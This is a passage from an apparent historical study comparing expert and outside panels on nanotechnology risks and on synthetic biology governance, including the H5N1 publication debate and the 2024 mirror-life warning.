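The academies' workshop brought together 42 scientists and engineers who worked in the field, from both universities and industry. They discussed likely developments over the next 20 years, along with health, safety and the environment. Some thought nanotubes and other nanoparticles might be hazardous in unpredictable ways and wanted more assessment of the risks. Participants also complained about exaggeration by scientists and writers, and some criticized large companies for becoming less willing to discuss their research.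 The participants had professional reasons to promote the field, but they did not call the particles safe. Surveys later found that nanotechnology scientists were more worried than the public about some health and environmental effects.

The working group had 14 members, about half of them from outside nanotechnology. Its chair was Ann Dowling, a mechanical engineer at Cambridge. Six members did research on nanoscale materials, devices or drugs: John Pethica, Mark Welland, John Ryan, Nicole Grobert, Roger Whatmore and Saul Tendler. Ray Oliver worked for the chemical company ICI. The others were Anthony Seaton, a specialist in occupational lung disease; Roland Clift, an environmental engineer; Nick Pidgeon, a psychologist who studied how people perceive risk; the philosopher Onora O'Neill; Deirdre Hutton, who chaired the National Consumer Council; and the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt.

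They also met civil society groups. CORDIS's *Civil society groups call for more communication between nanotechnology stakeholders* lists toxicity and grey goo among the topics raised, along with poverty, patents, military uses, the distribution of power and the expectation that technology would eradicate disabilities. Most of these topics concern who gains and who loses, which toxicologists have no special ability to judge.

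The working group concluded in July 2004 that many uses of nanotechnology posed no new risk to health or safety. It was concerned about free particles and tubes, as opposed to those fixed inside a solid object such as a tennis racket. The toxicity of the free ones could not be inferred from that of the same chemical in larger pieces, because they could probably enter cells more easily and had far more surface area for reactions. A gram of 10-nanometer spheres has 1,000 times the surface area of a gram of 10-micrometer spheres of the same material. Studies of air pollution and mineral dusts suggested that some manufactured nanoparticles would be more toxic, gram for gram, than coarser particles.

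The advice was specific, as can be seen from the recommendations reprinted in Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006):

- Factories and laboratories should treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous, and keep them out of waste streams.
- The government should prohibit the use of free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land or water until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.
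- Companies should assess whether particles could escape at any stage of a product's life, from factory to dump, and tell regulators what they found.
- The research councils should set up a center to study how toxic the particles were, how long they persisted and how people came into contact with them.

The group also wanted regulators to treat a familiar chemical as a new substance when a company made it in nanoparticle form. It did not recommend the general moratorium that the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organization, had demanded. A member of the working group, writing in Physics World, called the report "a welcome dose of common sense", while Corporate Watch said it vindicated those who had raised concerns.

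The mixed group therefore advised firmer restraints than the practitioners at the workshop. I would not put much of this down to membership, however.

The academies had asked the workshop to forecast developments, while the government had asked the working group to say where new regulation might be needed. Practitioners given the working group's task might well have made similar recommendations, since some of them already wanted more testing.

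### Two years without the research

In October 2006 the two academies complained that Britain had squandered its lead. The government had accepted the case for precaution, but the academies said it had neither committed enough money to safety research nor set a timetable. It mostly relied on researchers applying for ordinary grants, although the working group had warned that this would not produce interdisciplinary work. The academies had estimated that a research center would cost £5–6 million a year for ten years. The government's adviser, the Council for Science and Technology, calculated in 2007 that spending on the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials had averaged only about £600,000 a year.

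Officials found that they could not prohibit the release of free nanoparticles without evidence of harm, and with research delayed, nobody was likely to find such evidence. In the meantime they relied on companies to hold back voluntarily. The academies also objected that officials filled most of the places on the government's research task forces, and asked for more independent scientists and social scientists.

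A panel of ordinary citizens had meanwhile considered the use of nanoparticles to clean up land, in a "people's inquiry" run with the Environment Agency. The panel advised against using the particles until their long-term effects were known, advice very close to the working group's. As in Cambridge in 1977, lay people who had heard from experts ended up near the experts' position, which this time was to urge restraint.

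### The American strategy and its reviewers

The United States offers the closest comparison, because two groups with different ties to the field dealt with the same research plan within a year. In February 2008 the National Nanotechnology Initiative published a strategy for research on the environmental, health and safety effects of nanomaterials. Officials from 18 federal agencies prepared it. Some agencies were regulators, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and others funded the technology. Many of the program managers who agreed on the strategy also decided which research proposals to fund, so they were in effect assessing their own choices.

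The Initiative's coordination office had already asked the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US national academies, to review the strategy. The office under review also paid for the panel, whose 15 members are listed in National Research Council (2009). This mixed panel included people who made or studied nanomaterials, such as the chemists Moungi Bawendi and Vicki Colvin, toxicologists such as Günter Oberdörster, a California regulator, and one employee each from the American Chemistry Council (the chemical industry's trade association) and the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group.

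The committee was hardly neutral, since some members' views, or their employers', were already public. In a February 2008 post, *NNI's new strategy*, the Environmental Defense Fund had accused the Initiative of counting irrelevant projects as safety research. Andrew Maynard, another member, had told Congress in April that the field needed "clear and authoritative leadership from the top" (Maynard 2008).

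The National Research Council released its review on December 10, 2008. The committee judged the research plan, not the danger of nanomaterials, so its harsh verdict is not evidence that the materials were harmful. The National Nanotechnology Initiative responded on January 5 in the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009).

The committee found no evaluation of what scientists already knew. Officials had instead compared their research needs with a list of 246 projects funded in 2006, most of which concerned basic nanoscience or applications. The Initiative replied that it had already evaluated the science in a 2006 document, and cited the pages. About ten pages cover all five areas of research, so the committee was wrong if it meant that nobody had tried, but it had reason to find the attempt inadequate.

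The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy* criticized officials for not describing what they wanted to understand in five or ten years. They also seemed to have two aims, supporting nanotechnology and understanding its risks. The National Nanotechnology Initiative insisted that its vision was clear.

The strategy listed 25 research needs but no measurable goals, so there was no way to tell whether the agencies were making progress. The Initiative said that the individual agencies were responsible for milestones because Congress gave each its own powers and budget.

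The committee could not tell how officials had chosen their priorities, and it questioned some of the timing. For example, officials had described new ways of measuring surface area as critical but put off the research for ten years. The committee also suspected that existing projects had shaped the list of needs. The Initiative could fairly answer that it had published the list before it had the data on the projects.

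Officials had not estimated what the research would cost, yet they wrote that filling gaps in the research regulators needed should not come "at the cost of broad-based fundamental research". This is the closest the strategy comes to a reassuring conclusion. The committee found it surprising because nobody had worked out whether current spending was enough.

No person or organization would be held accountable for a failure. The Initiative replied that the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was ultimately responsible for all federal nanotechnology research. But the director was responsible for so much else that this left it largely unclear who would notice a missed deadline.

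**Outside views.** The committee wrote that officials had worked in "a federal vacuum". The Initiative called this one of the most glaring errors in the review and listed public meetings, comment periods, technical workshops and a joint submission from the chemical and semiconductor industries. Given that list, "vacuum" was an exaggeration. The committee kept the word in its published version, arguing that inviting comments is different from involving people in the work.

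The committee argued that agencies had "a vested interest in justifying the applicability of current efforts" and tended to ask what research they could do with their existing capabilities instead of what they should be doing. It recommended separating responsibility for promoting nanotechnology from responsibility for assessing its risks. Congress had done this for nuclear power in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission and created a separate regulator.

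The committee also called the conflict between promotion and safety a "false dichotomy", and the Initiative asked why a false dichotomy should justify a major reform. That is a fair question about the wording, but safety research can benefit a technology in the long run and still compete with other research for the same year's funding, and a manager responsible for both would have to choose between them.

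The Initiative also caught some real or apparent mistakes by the reviewers. They had referred to hundreds of millions of dollars for very high-resolution instruments, but all the measurement research in the 2006 list came to $26.6 million. In a draft of the review, they had said that scientists should study how particles move through the environment before studying their effects, but had ranked the research on movement last.

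The Initiative also objected to how the committee had interpreted its remit. It said it had written a broad strategy, not a "strategic plan", and had asked the committee five questions, mainly about whether the research topics, priorities and timing were appropriate. The committee had instead drawn up nine elements that any research strategy should have, including goals, resources and accountability, and judged the document against them. The National Academies describes the task as evaluating the "scientific and technical aspects" of the strategy and commenting in general terms on how it would support risk assessment. The second part of that task can justify the nine elements, but a separate budget authority is hard to fit within it. If the committee had kept to the five questions, it would probably have produced a milder review, with many suggestions about the order of experiments and little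 about who should be in charge.

### Which reviewers were independent?

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology also reviewed the same strategy, and its July 2008 letter was favorable. The Initiative complained that the committee had ignored this letter. But the council's co-chair, John Marburger, also directed the White House science office, and the Initiative named him as the official ultimately responsible for the research. His dual role is a good reason to give the letter less weight, though it does not make the letter wrong.

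The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, published a more independent outside review of one narrow question in March 2008. Its auditors neither worked on nanotechnology nor answered to the National Nanotechnology Initiative. They found that 22 of the 119 projects that agencies had reported as mainly safety research in 2006 were mainly about something else. This supports the complaint that safety research was overcounted, though it also suggests that most of the projects were reported correctly.

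Companies and environmental groups sided with the committee. On the day its report was released, eight organizations issued a joint statement, preserved in Environmental Defense Fund's *National Research Council* (2008). They included BASF, DuPont, the NanoBusiness Alliance and the Natural Resources Defense Council. All eight belonged to a coalition that had spent three years asking for more federal attention to the risks. Two of them, the American Chemistry Council and the Environmental Defense Fund, had employees on the committee, so their support was not wholly independent.

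Raymond David, a toxicologist at BASF, said in Scientific American's *Government Fails to Assess Potential Dangers of Nanotechnology* that one risk was that consumers would reject nanotechnology because nobody had studied how exposure affected people. He cited pesticides and genetically modified foods as past lessons. His concern complicates the simple theory that people with money at stake want to hear that a technology is safe, because a company in that position benefits from a finding of safety only if its customers believe it. The company would also benefit from having taxpayers pay for the research.

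The two documents are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of membership than they first appear. The committee's nanotechnology researchers joined in the criticism, and the agencies' group included regulators. The groups differed mainly in that one had written the plan and would have to carry it out. Officials also had to find wording acceptable to 18 agencies over which they had no authority, whereas reviewers are expected to find fault. The committee acknowledged that this structure might have made a better strategy impossible.

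### The revised strategy

In February 2009 the Initiative repeated its disagreement but promised an implementation plan. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (2009) put safety spending in fiscal 2008 at $58.6 million at least, nearly double the 2005 figure. In 2008 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to reform the Initiative's planning, but SSTI notes that the Senate never passed it.

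Officials then did much of what the committee had asked. They held public workshops in 2009 and 2010, published a draft for comment and finished a new strategy in October 2011. The strategy included an explicit vision and a sixth research area, on data and computer modeling. The coordination office also appointed someone to coordinate safety research. But the agencies kept control of their own budgets, and the same Initiative remained responsible for promoting the technology.

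Meanwhile the EPA had asked the National Research Council for a separate research strategy, as Congress had wanted. *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012), written by a new committee, credited the Initiative with progress, though the committee had seen only the draft of the revised strategy. The report again called for separate management and budgets for promotion and safety. Criticism had changed the plan's contents much more easily than its leadership.

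### What toxicologists found

Carbon nanotubes were among the most feared materials because some are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibers. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues injected several kinds into the abdomens of mice. Long, fairly straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring similar to that from long asbestos fibers, while short or tangled ones had little effect. Their coauthors included Seaton from the British working group and Maynard from the American committee. Injection bypasses the lungs, so the experiment could not show whether people would inhale enough to be harmed.

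Later work strengthened the concern about one material, a stiff carbon nanotube called MWCNT-7. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify other carbon nanotubes. Japanese researchers reported in 2016 that rats developed lung tumors after breathing MWCNT-7 for two years. In 2013, US workplace health officials had already recommended limiting workers' exposure to one microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic meter of air.

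Titanium dioxide, a white pigment also used in sunscreens, fits the working group's argument about surface area. In 2011 the same US officials recommended a mass limit for ultrafine particles that was one-eighth of the limit for larger ones. The evidence on skin exposure was more reassuring, since most studies found that the particles in sunscreen hardly got past the outer layer of dead cells.

No epidemic of disease from nanomaterials has appeared, but this is only modest reassurance about nanotubes, because any cancers like those caused by asbestos would usually take decades to develop. The British advice to treat all free nanoparticles as hazardous until tested was too cautious for some materials and about right for others, but nobody could have distinguished between them in 2004.

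### The panel records

| Fact | British workshop, 2003 | British working group, 2003–04 | US Initiative's strategy group, 2008 | National Research Council committee, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 42 scientists and engineers from universities and industry | 14 people, about half from outside nanotechnology | Officials from 18 agencies, including funders and regulators | 15 people: nanotechnology researchers, toxicologists, a regulator, and industry and environmental staff |
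| Convener | The two British academies | The two academies, for the government | The Initiative | National Research Council, at the request and expense of the Initiative's coordination office |
| Remit | Likely developments over 20 years, and issues they might raise | Uses, hazards, ethics and the need for regulation | What safety research the agencies should do | Whether the strategy was scientifically sound and would support risk assessment |
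| Verdict on the hazard | Nanoparticles possibly harmful; grey goo probably impossible | Free nanoparticles possibly toxic; no evidence for grey goo | None; it set out what agencies needed to learn | None; it judged the research plan |
| Stated confidence | Low on nanoparticles; many participants fairly sure about grey goo | Low on nanoparticles; high that many other uses posed no new risk | High that the balance of research was right | High that the plan lacked essential elements |
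| Action advised | More assessment and public debate | Treat free particles as hazardous, restrict releases and fund a research center | Continue coordinated research without taking money from basic science | Write a national plan with goals, budgets and separate accountability for safety |
| What came later | The working group used its findings | The academies complained in 2006 that the government had done too little | The Initiative revised the strategy in 2011 | The Initiative disputed the review but adopted parts of it; promotion and safety stayed together |

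## Synthetic biology and engineered pathogens, 2004 to 2026

By 2004 some biologists and engineers wanted to design bacteria to order, which they called synthetic biology. Bacteria already copy themselves, unlike the machines behind the grey goo scare. Genetic engineers had mostly moved single genes from one species to another. *The Promise and Perils of Synthetic Biology* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2006) explains that synthetic biologists hoped to assemble whole microbial genomes from standard parts, much as engineers build circuits from transistors and resistors. Jay Keasling's group at Berkeley had already given yeast several genes from sweet wormwood so that it would make the raw material for a malaria drug.

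Tucker and Zilinskas, who worked on arms control, listed three dangers: an organism could escape from a laboratory, an organism released on purpose could have harmful side effects, or somebody could make a weapon. The organizers of Asilomar had set weapons aside, but synthetic biologists could hardly do the same, because in 2002 scientists in New York State had made live poliovirus using DNA from commercial suppliers.

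### Synthetic Biology 2.0

In 2004, shortly after the field's first conference, the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed that companies check every order for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous pathogens, and that the machines and chemicals for making DNA require a license. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes this as one of the first proposals to screen all orders. Church's proposal was stricter than anything the US government has adopted since.

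About 300 people attended the second conference, Synthetic Biology 2.0, in Berkeley from May 20 to 22, 2006. Keasling and Drew Endy, then at MIT, wanted the participants to vote on safety measures on the last day. In *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity and Biosafety*, a page on the biologists' wiki OpenWetWare, they wrote that most ideas for improving safety would need new regulations, laws or treaties, but that the community could carry out some by itself. To find measures the community could carry out, policy researchers at Berkeley had interviewed more than two dozen synthetic biologists. Each measure had to have broad support among the interviewees and be able to reduce "the already-small risks posed by our discipline".

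The remit therefore left out anything that needed a law or that practitioners disliked. It also described the hazard as small before the discussion began.

OpenWetWare's *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity resolutions* (2006) lists the six proposals that remained, with comments from a preparatory meeting at MIT. The boldest was a boycott of any DNA company that was not screening its orders by January 1, 2007. Others included better watch-lists, a hotline that would give anyone expert advice before a worrying experiment, and a duty to investigate and report dangerous behavior. At the MIT meeting, Natalie Kuldell asked who spoke for the community and how it would enforce its decisions.

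*An Open Letter from Social Movements and other Civil Society Organizations* (2006), reproduced by Sciences Citoyennes, urged the scientists to withdraw their proposals for voluntary measures and join a wider debate. Its 38 signatories included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and an international union of food workers. They objected that the scientists had not consulted the rest of society and that voluntary measures would not work. On the second point they could quote the chair of a preparatory meeting in Boston, who did not expect the proposals to have much effect on misuse. Sue Mayer of the British group GeneWatch said in ETC Group's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006) that scientists could not "act as judge and jury".

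The signatories also blamed Asilomar for delaying regulation and for leaving out questions of ownership and social effects. The complaint about these omissions is fair, but the one about delay is harder to accept, since the NIH issued guidelines within 16 months, although these bound only the laboratories it funded.

The participants never voted on the code of conduct. *Synthetic biologists reject controversial guidelines* (The Kurzweil Library, 2006), summarizing a *New Scientist* report, says they decided against it. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported that they had yielded to public pressure and postponed it. Practitioners had raised many doubts of their own at MIT, so the campaigners were probably only partly responsible for the outcome.

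A week later the organizers published a draft for comment, OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006). It was much less reassuring than the meeting's invitation. The drafters cited a survey in which only five of 12 DNA companies systematically checked their orders. They wrote that DNA synthesis, as companies then practiced it, was "likely to eventually facilitate the production of threats to human and environmental health". Yet the measures had become weaker: the drafters promised better screening software and encouraged scientists to avoid companies that did not screen, but dropped the deadline, the hotline and the duty to report. They also endorsed talks with "all stakeholders" about governance, "including self-governance".

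Scientists can take a hazard in their field seriously and still want to avoid regulation. *Nature*'s reporter, quoted in UCSF's *Scientists Ponder Human Impacts of Synthetic Biology* (2006), thought the scientists hoped to "stave off attempts to set controls or limits on the field". That would explain why they described the danger frankly but proposed only voluntary remedies.

DNA companies formed a consortium that summer to coordinate their screening, partly because they wanted sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed, though other industry groups took up the work. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards. Officials instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010. As Epstein and colleagues recount, a presidential order in 2023 made screening a condition of federal research money,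 and another order reversed that requirement in 2025.

The 38 groups feared that self-governance would prevent legislation, and 20 years later the United States still has no general legal duty to screen DNA orders. But the Berkeley meeting is unlikely to be the main reason. It adopted no code, and the government received an official recommendation for mandatory standards within seven months of the meeting but did not follow it.

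### The presidential commission of 2010

On May 20, 2010, scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterial cell controlled by a genome they had synthesized from chemicals. The same day, President Obama asked his new bioethics commission to study the benefits and risks of synthetic biology and identify ethical boundaries for it.

*New Directions* (2010), a report by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, lists 13 commission members. Amy Gutmann, a political scientist and president of the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the commission, and James Wagner, the president of Emory University, was her deputy. The others were mostly physicians, lawyers and ethicists. Raju Kucherlapati, a geneticist at Harvard, probably worked closest to the field. Three members were federal employees, including Christine Grady of the NIH, which funded synthetic biology.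 The commission therefore fell just short of the definition of an outside review.

It held three public meetings and heard from 37 guest speakers. They included Venter, Church, Endy and Sydney Brenner, who had devised Britain's scheme for rating recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Jim Thomas of the ETC Group was the only speaker from a campaign organization.

The commission unanimously concluded that the field was capable of "significant but limited achievements posing limited risks". It saw no need for a moratorium, new regulations or a new agency. It argued in part that the Venter team had done less than the headlines suggested. The genome the team made was a variant of an existing one, and the team had put it into a living cell, so nobody had created life from chemicals alone. The commission regarded synthetic biology largely as an extension of genetic engineering, whose risks several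 agencies already regulated.

The members also relied on a principle they called regulatory parsimony, which allows only as much oversight as is "truly necessary" for safety, security and fairness. They thought too many restrictions could make people less safe by stopping researchers from developing safeguards.

The commission asked the government to keep looking for harms and to limit them as they emerged, a position it called "prudent vigilance". It rejected a common version of the precautionary principle, which requires people who want to go ahead with a technology to show first that it is safe. It also rejected the opposite, "proactionary" principle, which requires people who want to slow a technology down to show that it is dangerous. Its 18 recommendations included regular security reviews and a risk assessment before anyone released a synthetic organism into the environment, with exceptions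 for emergencies and for organisms equivalent to approved products. If the security reviews revealed serious gaps, the commission said, the government should consider mandatory controls on all researchers, including amateurs.

This is the clearest case so far of outsiders reaching a reassuring conclusion about a field. The commission based its conclusion partly on the fact that synthetic biologists had been discussing safety among themselves since at least 2004, and called their willingness to do so "both reassuring and essential". However, the drafters at Berkeley had warned that the existing trade in DNA would probably help someone to produce a threat. The commission was less worried than these insiders, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict. Some of the difference reflects real progress, because by 2010 most DNA companies belonged to groups with screening guidelines.

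On the day the report came out, 58 environmental, public interest and religious groups called its advice deeply flawed in a letter described in Friends of the Earth's *Groups Criticize Presidential Commission's Recommendations on Synthetic Biology* (2010). They said the commission had ignored the precautionary principle, reviewed the environmental risks inadequately and relied on industry to regulate itself. They also objected to its faith in "suicide genes", which are designed to make escaped organisms destroy themselves.

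The last objection has some merit, given Church's finding that crippled *E. coli* could survive on the remains of other bacteria. But the commission had offered suicide genes only as an example of a possible safeguard, and wanted rigorous testing first.

Darnovsky (2010), in *Bioethics Commission on Synthetic Biology*, pointed out that two newspapers had read the report very differently. In its headline, the *Washington Post* reported that the commission "urges caution", while the *New York Times* announced a "green light". The biotechnology industry's trade association welcomed the report. Almost anyone could interpret the phrase *prudent vigilance* to suit themselves, which may have helped the 13 commissioners agree on it.

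The two sides agreed more than they appeared to. The 58 groups wanted a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms, and the commission also considered release the most uncertain step. *Synthetic Biology*, a survey of the field's scientific literature, describes their main recommendations on environmental risk as "not incompatible". They still disagreed about what should happen while the risks of release were unknown.

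The commission's case against new restraints depended on the government being vigilant. Eighteen months later, the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, reviewed the government's progress. According to Medical Xpress' *Synthetic Biology Scorecard finds federal agencies responding to bioethics report* (2012), agencies had taken some action on 13 of the 17 recommendations it tracked but had fully addressed none. They had done nothing about two of the most important, risk assessment before release and reliable ways to contain organisms. The government had accepted the advice not to regulate, but had not done much of the work that was supposed to make that safe. The Regulatory Review's *Coalition Calls for Increased Oversight of Synthetic Biology* reports that a coalition led by Friends of the Earth later repeated the demand for a moratorium.

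### The bird flu papers

In 2011 and 2012, much the same group of people judged the same research twice and came to opposite conclusions. H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spreads between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might behave in people. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether it was safe to publish them.

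The NSABB was a mixed panel. Most members were life scientists, though few specialized in flu, and they served with experts on law and security. The NIH, which had helped pay for both studies, also ran the board's meetings.

In late 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the main findings but withhold the details. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members thought health officials needed to know that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, which nobody had been sure of before. But they worried that the details would let someone else make such a virus.

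In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting attended mainly by flu researchers and health officials. Most participants favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier and Kawaoka clarified their results and revised the papers. On March 29 and 30 the board met again to consider the new versions, along with unpublished evidence about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. All 18 voting members now supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

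The majority thought the revised papers did not describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and so would not soon help anyone do harm. They also believed knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that other countries would resent the United States for withholding information they could use. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus was probably as dangerous as its parent strain and that his paper would directly help someone misuse it. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not catch a new strain before it spread, and natural strains might evolve differently.

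Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. Two weeks later, his letter of complaint to the NIH leaked to the press. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter at length. It appeared in CIDRAP News, a news service published by the center that Osterholm directs. He wrote that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He believed they had been more interested in getting the government out of its difficulty than in weighing the risks, though he did not accuse them of a sinister motive.

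Osterholm complained that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He also objected that nobody who tracked H5N1 on the ground testified about whether the data would help. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, because it did not cover careless scientists working in unsafe laboratories. He asked the board to consult "disinterested subject matter experts" in future. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said Osterholm had made valid points.

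Amy Patterson of the NIH denied the charge, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. She said that officials had not designed the agenda to produce any particular outcome, and that Osterholm had misunderstood the board's task, which was to judge two revised papers, not to reconsider its advice on the original versions. The board reported consulting public health officials, security experts and journal editors, among others, but this does not answer Osterholm's point about who gave the technical evidence.

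Membership cannot explain the reversal. The new evidence seems to have made a difference, since even Osterholm changed his mind about Kawaoka's paper. The choice of speakers could have mattered more for Fouchier's paper, since three more dissenting votes would have produced a tie, but there is no way to test this.

The board's options had probably changed as well. Withholding the details made sense in 2011 if health officials who needed them could still get them. By March 2012 nobody had found a workable and legal way to share them selectively, and the board was still asking for one. A member who had wanted a compromise in 2011 now had to choose between publishing the research and suppressing it, and might have changed their vote without becoming any less worried.

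The US health secretary accepted the advice on April 20, 2012, and both papers were in print by the end of June. On the first day of the March meeting, the government had issued a new policy on risky biological research so that agencies would consider such problems before scientists did the experiments. From 2014 to 2017, it also paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. Nobody has publicly traced an outbreak or an attack to either paper. This is only weak evidence for the majority's view, because the minority could also have expected misuse to be rare.

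### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who know most about the problem believe that making one would take large investments and years of work, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

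In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems largely recognize germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium or respond too weakly. Many of the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through many environments and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists concluded that mirror cells could cause "unprecedented and irreversible harm", as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. They said they could not rule out such a disaster, which is a weaker claim than calling it likely.

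Several of the authors had seen a mirror cell as a long-term goal. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working toward one but stopped after studying the risks. As recently as 2019, the National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million in grants to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Church, Venter and Endy also signed the warning, as did David Relman, an infectious disease specialist who had been on the NSABB in 2012. The other signatories included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and two Nobel laureates, which made the group a mixed panel, although a self-appointed one.

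Dozens of specialists spent months on the question and produced a 299-page technical report. The mix of disciplines seems to have changed people's minds. A chemist may assume that a cell ordinary organisms can't recognize is isolated and therefore safe, while an immunologist sees a germ that the body can't detect. At Falmouth the infection specialists had made people less worried, so bringing in the right experts can evidently raise or lower a group's concern.

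Some signatories had hoped for a different answer. *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone*, a blog post, quotes one of them, the biologist Kevin Esvelt, as never having "more desperately wanted to be wrong". The blogger searched for skeptics and found few. The most detailed response came from David Manheim, a risk researcher, who first put the risk at effectively zero and later at around 10%. His estimate is a personal judgment, not based on any record of accidents.

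The warning about mirror life is good evidence that practitioners can turn against their own projects, but these scientists gave up fairly little. A mirror cell was at least a decade away, and they saw few benefits in it. Slides from a later National Academies event show that they recommended continuing work on mirror molecules for medicines and on ordinary synthetic cells. Fouchier and Kawaoka, by contrast, had finished their experiments and were waiting to publish. The mirror-life scientists did suggest that governments consider controls on technologies that lead toward mirror life, which could eventually require some of them to give up more.

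The funders' interests also differed from those in earlier episodes. *Technical report on mirror bacteria* names Open Philanthropy as a supporter. This foundation spends heavily on preventing global catastrophes, so any bias it had would probably be toward alarm. Open Philanthropy then joined the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations and the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison in supporting the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organizes further discussion of the risks.

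### Did outside reviewers agree?

Most of the institutions that considered the question in 2025 and 2026 accepted that mirror bacteria might be dangerous, but it is less clear whether they checked the argument independently. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that some of the scientists who issued the warning were planning conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. One of these scientists, the immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, said that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed. The conferences let more people question the findings, but scientists who had reached those findings helped to run the conferences.

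At the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the US National Academies held a workshop on the science, the risks and benefits, and possible controls on the steps that lead toward a mirror bacterium. The Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes the participants' discussion. It is not a consensus report, in which a committee reaches agreed conclusions on the evidence, so it can't be counted as endorsing or rejecting the warning.

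The policy research organization RAND was more definite. Its *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* accepts that making mirror life could create a risk of global catastrophe, and recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers to keep anyone from making it. RAND's researchers argue that secrecy would not work because the materials and skills are already spread around the world. But RAND was not entirely separate from the original group. It has received money from Open Philanthropy for research on biosecurity and AI, and Matthew Nicotra, who signed the 2024 warning, also co-wrote *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026).

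UNESCO's bioethics committee, which was further removed from the field, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Because its members are ethicists, lawyers and scientists, its recommendation is better evidence of what to do under uncertainty than of whether the immunologists are right.

The main published objection concerns how far any limits should reach. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were still a distant prospect and that fear of them should not hold back research on the molecules. He has an obvious stake in that research, but the scientists who warned about mirror organisms also wanted it to continue. The harder question is which step toward a mirror cell should be the last one allowed.

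Funders have acted faster than legislators. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that several US funders have said they will not support attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The outside reviewers have therefore mostly agreed with the policy, but they have relied heavily on the group that raised the alarm for their understanding of the biology. A review by a team that had no part in the warning and no money from its funders would be a better test.

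### The panel records

| Fact | Synthetic Biology 2.0, 2006 | Presidential commission, 2010 | NSABB, late 2011 | NSABB, March 2012 | Mirror life authors, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 300 participants, mostly practitioners, with some ethicists, lawyers and officials | 13 people, mostly physicians, lawyers and ethicists | Life scientists, with experts on law and security | Much the same; 18 voted | 38 scientists, including synthetic biologists, immunologists and ecologists |
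| Convener | The field's own conference organizers | President Obama | US government, through the NIH | US government, through the NIH | The authors, with support from Open Philanthropy |
| Remit | Safety measures the community could adopt without new laws | Benefits, risks and ethical boundaries of the field | Whether to publish two H5N1 papers | Whether to publish the revised papers | Whether mirror bacteria were feasible and how dangerous they would be |
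| Verdict on the hazard | "Already-small" before the meeting; the later draft warned of likely threats from DNA synthesis | Limited risks at present | Details could help someone to cause serious harm | Majority: no near-term danger from publication; six dissented on Fouchier's paper | Possible catastrophe for people, animals and plants |
| Stated confidence | No single estimate | Fairly high about existing work, lower about future work | High enough for a unanimous vote | Unanimous on one paper; divided on the other | Could not rule out the worst case |
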